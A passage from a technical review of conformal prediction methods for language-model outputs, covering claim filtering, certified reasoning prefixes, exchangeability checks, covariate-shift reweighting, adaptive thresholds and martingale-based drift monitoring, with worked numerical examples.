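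On MATH, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. GPT's error rate fell from 28% on its first attempt to 10% when it completed solutions that the coherent filter had cut at α = 5%, compared with 26% for solutions from the original filter. The approach doesn't suit biographies, for which the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles. GPT-4o also struggled with long solutions.

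*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the graph. Its method, CROP, gives each step a risk score and keeps the solution up to the first step whose score exceeds a threshold. A step normally relies only on earlier steps, so everything it needs is kept. However, CROP also discards any correct steps that come later. The loss is 1 if the kept part contains an error and 0 otherwise. This loss never increases as the threshold gets stricter, so conformal risk control applies directly.

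At α = 5%, CROP kept 97% of the steps in arithmetic problems and 82% in school word problems (GSM8K). Keeping or rejecting whole solutions at the same target retained 96% and 78%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the thresholds in the paper's two sample solutions were 0.995 for arithmetic and 0.156 for word problems, so a threshold for one kind of problem can be useless for another.

Cheung and colleagues then gave the kept steps to four other models to finish. Accuracy was up to 5.5 points higher than with the best alternative in five of eight combinations of model and dataset, and about a point lower in the other three. Among solutions that originally had a wrong result, keeping steps beyond the first error made the models about 20 points less accurate than giving them the question alone.

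The 5% also applies to all solutions, including those that originally had no errors. The two datasets had 2,819 solutions and 1,006 wrong steps, so at most 36% of the solutions contained an error. A 5% overall rate therefore allows CROP to leave an error in at least 14% of the faulty solutions. Empty results count as successes here too, and made up 6.4% of the results for word problems.

### Splitting and rewriting

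The theorem applies to a list of labelled claims. Its guarantee can fail to hold for the text the user reads, either when a program splits the answer into claims or when it merges the remaining claims.

Splitting can change what a claim means. "For children, the dose is 5 mg" might become "The dose is 5 mg", which a judge thinking of adults would accept. If the tool cuts sentences from the original text instead of rebuilding the text from the claims, any statement the splitter did not extract stays in without a label.

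The splitter can also fail to produce a usable list. The implementation in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) allows up to three attempts. A contract should specify what the tool does if they all fail. Returning nothing preserves the guarantee but adds another empty answer. If the firm instead leaves such answers out of the calibration set but shows them to users unfiltered, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

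Even with a perfect splitter, the filter can remove information that readers need. Suppose an answer correctly states that adults take 5 mg twice daily and that patients with kidney disease take half that dose. If the filter removes only the second claim, the remaining claim still counts as correct, but following it could harm patients with kidney disease.

Mohri and Hashimoto assume that merging the remaining claims produces a correct text exactly when all of those claims are correct. They instruct GPT-4 not to add anything, but nothing ensures that it complies. One of their merged biographies describes the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar as pursuing sport "despite his condition", although the text no longer mentions one. If merging adds an error to 3% of all answers, a 90% guarantee for the claims is only an 87% guarantee for the text.

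They suggest showing the claims alongside the text so that users can compare them. A firm could also have judges label the merged texts during calibration. The main theorem then holds without the assumption about merging, but the labelling takes much more work. For an answer with 20 claims, the judges might have to read 20 different versions of the text instead of labelling 20 short claims.

### Choosing among whole answers

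*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that draws several complete answers, discards those with low scores, and picks one of the rest at random, without cutting or rewriting it. This approximates sampling from a posterior distribution, which here is the model's own distribution conditional on a high score.

Each claim's score estimates the probability that the claim is correct, given that all earlier claims are correct. The answer's score is the product of its claims' scores, so an answer whose claims score 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.95 gets about 0.89.

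If these estimates were perfectly calibrated, the product would be the probability that the whole answer is correct. The firm could then set the threshold at 1 − α without labelled examples, and the product would also be informative about the individual answer. Real scorers aren't perfectly calibrated. Suppose a scorer gives every claim 0.99 when only 90% are correct. An answer with five claims then gets 0.95, but the probability that all five are correct is 59%.

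For the actual tool, Emmenegger and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any scorer and does not require calibrated probabilities, as long as the questions are exchangeable and the model draws its answers independently. Like the other conformal guarantees, it is distribution-free and marginal.

In the experiments, the tool draws 20 answers to each question and gives each a weight of 0.045. A fixed reply, "I don't know", gets the remaining 0.1. The tool then picks at random from the fixed reply and the answers that pass the threshold, in proportion to their weights. If ten answers pass and two of them contain errors, the probability of returning an error is 0.09/0.55, or 16%. If only one answer passes, the tool replies "I don't know" 69% of the time.

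This error probability can rise as the threshold gets stricter, so before applying conformal risk control, the method replaces it with its largest value at the given threshold or any stricter one, as Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest for such losses. This fix was useless for the error rate among released answers, but it works here because the loss is never negative and falls to zero once only the fixed reply is left. The proof covers a tool that picks from a finite batch in this way, but for a tool that samples from the exact posterior distribution, the guarantee holds only in the limit of very large batches.

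With Llama 3.3 70B, the new method and a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter both met their targets on 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. On MATH, the filter often returned incomplete solutions at targets of 60% and above. The new method did not always give a solution, but those it gave were more likely to reach the correct result as the target rose.

Results on biographies were more mixed. The new method returned more complete biographies but refused more often, and GPT-5.4 rated the filter's output higher on average when refusals were included. The guarantee also counts refusals as correct. If all 20 drafts about an obscure person contain a mistake, "I don't know" is the only correct output the new method can give. Among the biographies it did return, slightly fewer were free of errors than among the filter's non-empty ones.

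## Checking that calibration data represent future use

Every guarantee described so far requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. In experiments, researchers usually ensure this by splitting one dataset at random, as in *From Debate to Decision* (2026), a study of models that debate a question before answering. A hospital that calibrates on last month's questions can't include next month's in a random split, so it has to check whether anything that affects the questions, answers or labels will change between calibration and use.

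### What has to stay the same

| What may change | How the change breaks exchangeability | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks, and about what | New users or topics bring harder or easier questions | The mix of departments and topics in the log; the scores on incoming questions |
| Prompt template | The same question yields different answers and scores | The firm's version records; a rerun of old questions |
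| Model version | The same question yields different answers and scores | The provider's version number; a rerun of old questions |
| Sampling settings | More random sampling, for example, makes repeated answers agree less often, which shifts any score based on agreement | The configuration log; a rerun of old questions |
| Retrieved documents | New, missing or outdated documents change the answers | Records of the document collection; the share of questions for which the search finds nothing |
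| Judge | The same answer gets a different label | A sample of old answers that the new judge labels again |

The firm usually controls the prompt template, model version and sampling settings, so it can keep them fixed and recalibrate after any change. *Consilience* (2026), a system that manages communication between several agents, collects its calibration runs with the controller, routing policy, model, prompts and scoring procedure fixed. *C-GRPO* (2026), a training method, changes the model during training. Its exchangeability argument applies to each saved version of the model separately, so the guarantee for a threshold from one version does not extend to the next.

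A provider may also update a model without changing its name. The firm can catch this by rerunning, say, 200 old questions every week and comparing the scores with the original ones. This can't reveal a change in what people ask, so the firm can also look at the scores on incoming questions, where longer lists or more abstentions are a warning sign. Neither check needs new labels.

Both checks fail when the correct answer changes. If a regulator halves the recommended dose of a medicine, pharmacists may ask the same questions and the model may give the same answers with the same scores. Those answers would now be wrong, but only labels collected after the change would show it.

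*SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests single inputs instead of the whole stream. It computes a p-value for whether the model's uncertainty about a question is unusual compared with the calibration set, and the tool can then decline the unusual questions. At a 5% level, such a test would also reject up to about 5% of ordinary questions. It would probably miss an unfamiliar question on which the model is confidently wrong, because the model's uncertainty would look normal.

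### Choosing the unit of calibration

A log of 1,000 questions may contain far fewer than 1,000 independent examples. Suppose five pharmacists each asked 200 of the questions, and each works with one kind of medicine, so the correct answers to any one pharmacist's questions all have nearly the same score. The log then works like a calibration set of five. For a 90% target, the usual rule sets the threshold at the 901st smallest score, which belongs to the pharmacist with the highest scores. The correct answer to a question from a sixth pharmacist then has about a 5/6 chance, or 83%, of scoring below that threshold.

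In milder cases, dependence mainly makes the threshold less reliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey sampling for this, the design effect:

1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the average number of questions per user, and ρ is the correlation between two questions from the same user. With 1,000 questions from 100 users and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the set is equivalent to about 270 independent questions. The standard deviation of the tool's true coverage rises from about 1 percentage point to about 1.8. The effect can be larger on real benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions can more than triple standard errors, which is the same as losing about eight ninths of the sample. Repeated answers to one question also form such a group, so *evalci* (2026), a software library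 for comparing evaluations, resamples whole groups when it computes error margins.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, adapt conformal prediction to grouped data, such as children in classrooms. They assume that the groups are exchangeable with each other and that the observations within each group are too. With K calibration groups, each group gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its observations, and an added infinite score gets the remaining 1/(K + 1). The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α. With five pharmacists, the real scores hold only 83% of the weight, so at a 90% target the threshold is infinite and the tool must return every candidate. Excluding any candidate at that target requires at least nine pharmacists.

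This guarantee concerns one question from a new user, so every user counts equally. Suppose a tenth of users send half of all questions, and the tool fails on all their questions but succeeds on everyone else's. Coverage is 90% for a random user's question but 50% over all questions. The contract should therefore specify whether coverage is averaged over users or over questions. Predicting for a user who already appears in the data is a different problem, which *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses.

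Conversation turns don't fit this method because they are not exchangeable, even within their group. The fifth question usually depends on the fourth answer. A firm can instead treat a whole conversation as one example and set the loss to 1 if any answer is wrong. It can also calibrate each turn separately. *Consilience* does something similar for rounds of discussion, using only the calibration runs that reach a given round. The round must be fixed in advance. *From Debate to Decision* states that its guarantee does not cover a debate that stops as soon as one candidate remains, because the stopping point then depends on the data.

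Agent runs raise the same problem, since each step depends on what happened before. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. The whole run succeeds half the time if the steps always succeed or fail together, but never if one step always fails when the other succeeds. The success rate for runs therefore can't be calculated from the success rates for single steps alone.

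In ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore by text command, steps were more likely to succeed when the preceding steps had no errors, for both models tested. Chains of questions showed a positive correlation between steps in only one of four conditions, and it was small. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) also reports positive correlation between steps and attributes it to shared inputs and shared model representations. A firm that wants to promise something about whole runs should calibrate on whole runs, even though this means labelling 999 runs instead of 999 steps.

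### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If calibration examples come from one distribution and new cases from another at distance d, then

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α − d.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short proof. For any fixed threshold, the probability that the correct answer scores at or below it changes by at most d, because d bounds the change in the probability of any event. Averaging over calibration sets cannot make the change larger.

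Suppose a new cancer ward starts using the pharmacists' tool and sends 15% of all questions. Then d is at most 0.15, and guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 75%. Actual coverage would fall that far only if the tool failed on every new question and the new questions replaced only ones it would have covered. If the other 85% of questions have the same mix as before, guaranteed coverage is 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%. Actual coverage could also rise if the new questions are easy. In relative terms, the error limit grows most for strict guarantees, with a 1% limit becoming 16%.

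The same distance can be used when users adapt to the tool, for instance by rewording their questions until the list gets shorter. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) calibrates for the changes it expects users to make. Coverage then falls below its target by at most the average distance between the expected changes and the actual ones.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the data. Let Z be the sequence of n calibration examples followed by the new case, let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new case and example i swapped, and let S(·) be the resulting list of scores. Then

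P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n+1)) Σᵢ d(S(Z), S(Zⁱ)),

where d(·,·) is again the total variation distance and the sum runs over the calibration examples. Under exchangeability, no swap changes the distribution, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns. The bound can be useful even when the data are far from exchangeable as a whole. Shuffling a year of data might make a trend disappear, while swapping two noisy cases would be almost impossible to notice.

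If the cases are independent, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between example i and the new case. Suppose a firm labels equally many questions in each of 12 weeks, uses the tool in week 13, and the distribution of questions moves by at most 0.01 per week. The distances to week 13 then average at most 0.065. Doubling this gives 0.13, so a 90% guarantee falls to at least 77%. When all calibration examples come from one distribution, the simpler bound is better because it has no factor of two. Barber and colleagues also allow weights that make recent examples count for more.

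For text, d is very hard to estimate. Nearly every question in a log is unique, so even two samples from the same stream share few exact questions, and comparing question frequencies directly would give an estimate close to 1. Correia and Louizos call the estimation impractical without formulas for the two distributions. A classifier that distinguishes old questions from new ones gives only a lower bound on d. If it is right on 60% of an even mix of old and new questions, d is at least 0.2, but a better classifier might show that d is larger.

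Comparing the distributions of scores instead of texts helps in theory. If every new question began with a greeting and no calibration question did, the total variation distance between the text distributions would be 1, even though the scores might hardly change. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller. But these are the scores of correct answers, so someone has to label new questions to compute them, and a firm with enough new labels can measure coverage directly.

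For classification, Correia and Louizos avoid the need for labels by computing the scores of all possible classes, which limits the range of the true class's unknown score. Their main tests used images. Free text has no complete list of possible answers to score.

### Calibrating on the wrong data

Chen and colleagues tested how conformal factuality, which removes doubtful claims, performs with mismatched calibration data. In their pipeline, a model answers a question using a reference text. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, splits the answer into claims and merges those that remain after scoring and filtering. They supplied a suitable reference for every question, so the results don't include search engine failures.

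| Dataset | Questions in the filtering tests | Reference text |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Biographies of 601 people | The person's Wikipedia page |
| MATH | 1,050 competition problems | Background knowledge written by GPT-5 nano |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 search queries | The long answer supplied with the dataset |

The models came from four open families (Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss) and ranged from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. Larger models were better scorers within the Llama family, but not within Qwen3 or SmolLM2. On biographies, a 184-million-parameter model trained to check whether one text supports another did about as well as the much larger ones.

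Even with matching calibration data, the filter removed many true claims at high targets and left many answers empty. To measure how useful the remaining claims were, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 nano check whether each filtered answer still contained enough correct information to answer the question. They calculated the share of answers that did, first among all answers and then among only those that had been sufficient before filtering. The second share excludes the answering model's own failures. It was usually higher, so some of the insufficient answers had already been insufficient before filtering.

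Chen and colleagues then calibrated on GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, and applied the resulting threshold to answers from small open models. The share of answers without false claims fell below the target, especially at high targets and on MATH. Some scorers seemed robust to the change with Qwen3-4B, but they kept few true claims, and their advantage disappeared with Llama 3.2 3B. The paper concludes that calibration data must come from the same answering model and scorer that the deployed tool uses.

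That advice is sound, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model, because the labeller changed too. People labelled the GPT-4 claims, and GPT-5 nano labelled the others. Each calibration set also had only 50 examples. With so few, chance alone moves the true rate by about 4 points at a 90% target, so small shortfalls are not very informative.

Another test kept the calibration data the same but replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with plausible false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote the false claims, and the test used only those that a model rated as something it might have written itself. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose, and on MATH it dropped quickly even at 10%. Very high targets sometimes raised it again, but they also removed many more true claims.

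A simple calculation shows that a drop of this size is plausible. Suppose an answer has 20 true claims and the filter misses each false claim with 5% probability, independently of the others. If false claims replace 10% of the true ones, at least one of the two false claims gets through the filter in about 10% of answers. That rises to 23% of answers when false claims replace 25% of the true ones, and to 40% when they replace half.

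Finally, Chen and colleagues added false claims to the calibration answers as well as the test answers, where they kept the share at 25%. Calibrating with 10% false claims left factuality below the target, calibrating with 25% restored it, and 50% made the filter stricter than necessary. But even with 25% in both sets, the filter left far more answers empty than when neither set had added false claims, and the effect was largest on MATH. The scores did not separate false claims from true ones well enough, so a threshold that removed the false claims also removed most of the answer. A firm would also have to guess the share in advance, and guessing too low breaks the guarantee.

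All these rates depend on GPT-5 nano's judgments. On 200 biography claims, it agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other (73%). But if two people disagree on more than a quarter of claims, a 95% factuality rate depends heavily on whose labels the firm uses.

### What an average hides

Even if nothing changes after calibration, a 90% guarantee can mean 95% coverage on nine tenths of prompts and 45% on the rest, since 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. A guarantee for every input would prevent this, but it is impossible without further assumptions. If one question in 100,000 is of a certain kind, a calibration set of 999 questions has a 99% chance of containing none of that kind. The correct answers to these questions could follow any pattern, and the calibration data would look the same. A method that promises 90% coverage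 for this kind of question, whatever the pattern, must therefore include each possible answer about 90% of the time, as it would if it scored answers at random. For answers that are numbers with no upper limit, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that the expected length of the interval must be infinite for almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. Assuming that similar questions have similar error rates would avoid this problem, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

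The same paper also considers a weaker guarantee of coverage 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share s of the population, without naming the subgroups. A crude way to achieve this is to keep the overall error rate at or below αs, because then even a subgroup that contains all the errors has an error rate of at most α. For 90% coverage in every subgroup of at least 10% of the population, this requires 99% coverage overall, which usually means much longer lists. The paper proves that no method can do substantially better under every distribution.

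Lee and colleagues offer a partial remedy for data with several independent outcomes per input. Their method keeps the average of the inputs' squared error rates at or below α². With α = 10%, the limit is 0.01. The split above has an average of about 0.03, so the method rules it out.

Guarantees are much easier to provide for groups that the firm names in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the firm can calibrate each one separately. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied overlapping groups, using biographies of 8,541 people that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B wrote. They formed 77 groups from attributes such as sex and from pairs of attributes. With one threshold for everyone, the overall rate of fully correct biographies was almost exactly on target, but the average group missed its target by up to 10 percentage points.

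One of their remedies starts with the overall threshold, finds the group with the largest size-weighted error, recalibrates the threshold for that group, and repeats. The other adds group membership to a regression that predicts the threshold, much as Cherian and colleagues do. The two remedies reduced the group errors for both models and every score, but did not eliminate them.

Group-wise guarantees also protect against some changes in use. If coverage is 90% for adults and 90% for children, it stays at 90% whatever the mix, provided the distribution of questions within each group stays the same. The new cancer ward would not lower coverage if the firm had already calibrated separately for cancer questions.

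Small groups are a practical problem. In the biography data of Cherian and colleagues, people with the least-viewed Wikipedia pages made up 1.5% of the calibration examples, or about 88 of 5,890. If a separate threshold is set from 88 examples, its true coverage varies by about 3 percentage points. The tool must also recognise the group from the question. If a pharmacist doesn't mention that the patient is a child, the tool will apply the threshold for adults.

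## Monitoring and recalibrating when inputs change

When a hospital opens a cancer ward, the firm that runs the pharmacists' tool sees the new questions immediately, but it learns which answers were right only when someone checks them. The firm can use the questions alone to reweight its old calibration examples or to decline questions that look unusual. If checked answers keep arriving, it can also keep adjusting the threshold and test whether exchangeability still holds.

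### Reweighting the calibration examples

Suppose nine of the 999 calibration questions were about cancer, and cancer questions now make up 15% of the stream. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by weighting each calibration example. The weight is the density of its input in the new stream divided by its density in the old one:

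w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x).

A cancer question gets a weight of 0.15/0.009, or about 16.7, and any other question gets 0.85/0.991, or about 0.86. The threshold follows the same rule as for grouped data, except that the added infinite score gets the new question's weight. If all weights are 1, the result is the ordinary conformal threshold.

The usual guarantee then holds under covariate shift, where the mix of questions may change but the relation between a question and its correct answer may not. The model must also answer as it did before. If a regulator halves a dose and the questions stay the same, every weight is 1, so the old threshold stays in place even though some correct answers have changed. Barber and colleagues note that the weights must also be exact or close to it. According to *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), standard covariate shift also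 requires that the new distribution not depend on the calibration data. This condition would fail if pharmacists reworded their questions in response to the tool's lists, because the calibration data determine how long those lists are.

Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ².

If 15% of questions concern cancer, the 999 weighted calibration examples have an effective sample size of about 310. If the firm moves the tool to a cancer hospital where 90% of questions concern cancer, the effective sample size falls to about 11. For a new cancer question there, the infinite score gets 9.1% of the weight, as does each of the nine cancer scores in the calibration set. A 90% target allows at most 10% of the weight above the threshold, which leaves less than 1% for real scores, so the threshold cannot be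 lower than the highest cancer score. With only eight cancer questions in the calibration set, the tool would have to return every candidate, and with none, there would be no cancer scores to reweight.

For text, the firm also has to estimate the weights. It can do this by training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. If the training data has equal numbers of both, a question with an 80% predicted probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) first turns each question into an embedding of 384 numbers, because density ratios for raw text are practically impossible to estimate. The paper also replaces the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. This keeps one strange question from making the tool return everything, and it gives a single threshold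 for a batch of new questions.

Lin and colleagues tested this method, DS-CP, on six-option multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another. This gave 272 ordered pairs of subjects for each of 16 open models. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several models. DS-CP raised the median coverage for all 16 models and left fewer pairs far below the target, but its prediction sets were somewhat larger. Coverage rose most where it had been lowest. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift, although any method that enlarges the sets would produce some of the same pattern, because coverage that is already high has little room to rise.

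DS-CP does not restore the 90% guarantee, because its lower bound subtracts a term for how much the score distributions differ, and nobody can measure that term without labels from the new subject. The method becomes more cautious when few calibration examples are relevant. The infinite score's share of the weight lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), or 8% to 23% for an effective sample size n_eff of 11. Whenever this share exceeds 10%, a tool with a 90% target returns every option.

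Reweighting can also fail without visible signs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied it to four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. For three of them, the program that estimated the weights could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore estimated that every calibration prompt was extremely unlikely in the new stream and gave them all the minimum weight. Equal weights have no effect, so the threshold was the same as without reweighting. The effective sample size would not reveal the problem, because it is highest when all weights are equal. A firm should therefore also check how well the program that estimates its weights separates old questions from new ones.

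Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers partly solved the problem. Measured coverage on prompts from a later period rose by 33 percentage points for the classifier Llama Guard and by 20.5 points for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat the measurement for the other kinds of change.

### Declining unusual questions

SConU screens out questions with a small p-value. If u is the model's uncertainty about a new question and N is the number of calibration questions, then

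p = (1 + number of calibration questions with uncertainty ≥ u)/(N + 1).

Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark. When they calibrated on psychology questions with a target error of 28%, the prediction sets missed the correct answer to 83% of the mathematics questions. With screening, the figure was 15%.

The two figures are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues also changed the score, from the model's probabilities to how often each answer appeared among repeated samples. The 15% covers only the questions that passed the screen, so a buyer should ask how many did. In a stricter version of the test, every set for the remaining questions held exactly one option, and most error rates were zero. This suggests that the screen kept mainly questions that were easy for the model.

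Screening had little effect within a single subject, where the calibration and test questions came from the same source. For Qwen2 7B on health questions, it lowered the average error rate from 10.2% to 9.4% at a 10% target.

Screening can remove some questions that the calibration set doesn't represent, but it does not restore the theorem for those that pass.

### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

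Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop exchangeability altogether. Their method requires a label after each answer and uses it to change the error level for the next one:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − error_t).

Here α is the fixed target, α_t is the level the tool uses for question t, and error_t is 1 if the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how fast the tool reacts. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which enlarges the next set, and a success raises it by 0.001.

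The long-run error rate approaches α for any sequence of questions, even one that an adversary has chosen. To prove this, add up the updates for T questions. The intermediate levels cancel:

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(Tα − number of errors).

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives

average error = α − (α_{T+1} − α_1)/(γT).

The level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When it falls to zero or below, the tool returns every candidate and cannot miss, so the level rises. When it reaches 1 or more, the tool returns nothing and always misses, so the level falls. Because the level is bounded, the last term shrinks as T grows. In the example, starting from α_1 = 10%, the average error is within 91/T of the target, which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 0.9 after 10,000.

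Free text has no complete list of candidates, so the proof requires some other output that never counts as an error, such as withholding the answer.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it concerns only the average over the stream. A tool can meet it despite a long run of failures. Suppose the first 500 questions are easy and the tool makes no errors. The level climbs from 10% to 60%, and the lists get very short. Then the cancer ward opens, and the tool misses the correct answer 56 times in a row before the level is back at about 10%. The error rate over all 556 questions is 10.1%, almost exactly on target, even though all the errors came after the ward opened.

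A larger step size would end the bad run sooner but make the lists vary more in quiet periods. The rule also can't update on labels that haven't arrived, so if pharmacists check answers a week later, the tool keeps using the old level for that week.

### Betting against exchangeability

The online rule adjusts to change but does not show whether a change has occurred. A firm that has promised a hospital 90% coverage needs to know when the assumption behind that promise has failed. Testing for change every week at a 5% significance level would not work well, because a year of independent tests would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changed.

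Conformal test martingales monitor for changes by betting on a sequence of p-values. Once a new question is labeled, its correct answer is scored, and the p-value is the share of scores at least as high, with ties broken at random. The new case then joins the comparison set. If all the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so earlier p-values don't help predict the next one.

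As in the betting bound for thresholds, a gambler starts with one unit of money. Before each p-value, the gambler chooses ε = −1, 0 or 1, and the result multiplies the money by

1 + ε(p − 0.5).

Since p averages 0.5 under exchangeability, the bet is fair whatever the gambler chooses. If the tool gets worse, correct answers receive higher scores and smaller p-values, so a gambler who chooses −1 gets richer. For example, if the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a gambler who keeps choosing −1 typically needs about 21 labelled cases to turn one unit into 100.

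If the alarm goes off when the money reaches c units, then

P(a false alarm ever occurs) ≤ 1/c.

A gambler who starts with one unit and stops on reaching c units is still playing a fair game, so the expected money at that point is at most one unit. The probability of reaching c units therefore cannot exceed 1/c. With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often anyone checks the result. This guarantee, which statisticians call anytime-valid, limits only false alarms, so a long period without an alarm does not prove that the assumption still holds.

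Ordinary martingales react to any change, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses weighted p-values, with weights that a classifier learns from the changing inputs. Its main martingale instead tests the hypothesis that the weights are right and that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. A second martingale tracks the inputs alone. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the likely cause is a change in how labels depend on inputs. If both do, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct, although both kinds of change could have happened together.

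In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the inputs after 500 cases in a way that didn't reduce coverage. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. The researchers then changed the relation between inputs and labels, and counted how many cases each method took to detect the change.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Test of the error rate | Martingale with restarts | Error-rate monitor with restarts |
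|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The first two methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, while the last two give a weaker guarantee of at least 20,000 cases on average before a false alarm. The martingale was more than three times as fast under the stricter guarantee, but under the weaker one it was clearly faster on only one dataset. The martingale tests for any change in the scores, while the competing methods test for an error rate above the target.

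These tests used tables and images rather than text, and every case had a label. If a hospital checks 20 answers a week, a delay of 116 to 190 labelled cases would last about six to ten weeks. The method's main theorem also needed a correction, because the first four versions of the paper omitted the condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues report that their practical method meets this condition, so its results still hold.

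### Detecting a change without labels

A monitor that uses only the model's scores needs no labels, so it can be faster. Leong measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a safety classifier's last 100 or 200 scores and a fixed reference sample. In 800 simulated streams, covering four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes without raising a false alarm in a matching unchanged stream. With a window of 100, detection took 40 prompts on average.

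Most of the changed prompts were harmful, while the reference prompts were benign. The monitor detected this difference, but the experiment did not measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate. Even a classifier that correctly flagged every harmful prompt would have set off the alarm. Like any check without labels, the monitor would also miss a change that affected only the correct answers, such as the halved dose.

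False alarms were also 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic, unless Leong reset the alarm level using traffic of the same kind. Unlike the 1/c bound for martingales, this alarm level comes from simulated streams and holds only for streams like them.

The changes a monitor can detect also depend on which statistic it tracks. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options. When only the frequencies of the correct options changed, monitors that tracked confidence or embeddings missed the change. A test that counted how often the model chose each option in its last 50 decisions detected 95% to 99% of these changes. A firm would probably need several monitors and should divide the allowed false-alarm probability among them.

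### Moving a threshold to a new dataset

Kotte tested large changes by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another. For finding names, the thresholds went from news articles to social media posts or Wikipedia, and for answering questions, from trivia questions to Google queries. The target was at most 10% errors among released answers. A fixed threshold missed it in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and so did the online rule with each of seven step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. The combinations that met the target released almost no answers.

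But the experiment is a poor test of the online rule. Kotte's tool releases an answer if the answer's reliability score is at or above a threshold, so an error should raise the threshold. The published update lowers it, so the tool releases more answers after each error. This would explain why eight of the 16 runs withheld at most 10% of answers, even though the model's average loss on the new data was between 45% and 75%. In a separate test with gradual change, Kotte reports that the rule reduced missed targets from 15 of 25 to one, but that result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

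A corrected rule would still miss this target. It controls the error rate over all questions, so a tool that meets a 10% limit and releases 40% of its answers can still be wrong on 25% of the answers it releases. The new datasets were also so difficult that, by Kotte's minimum for abstention, any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers.

Kotte's alternative is an anytime-valid monitor. For each possible threshold, it keeps an upper confidence bound on the average error of the answers that threshold would have released so far. It releases a new answer only at a threshold whose bound is below the target. In the 16 transfers, it could not certify any threshold, so it withheld practically everything and never missed the target. It was useful on easier data, where, for example, it released 65% of one model's outputs on a data-extraction task with no errors.

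This bound applies to the average error rate over past answers, so the monitor can be slow to detect a sudden change. Suppose 10,000 answers have been released under a threshold with 2% errors, and the error rate then jumps to 50%. The average reaches 10% only after another 2,000 answers, 1,000 of them wrong. The bound includes a safety margin, so the tool stops somewhat earlier. Restarting the average every month would help, but each restart requires enough labels to certify a threshold again.

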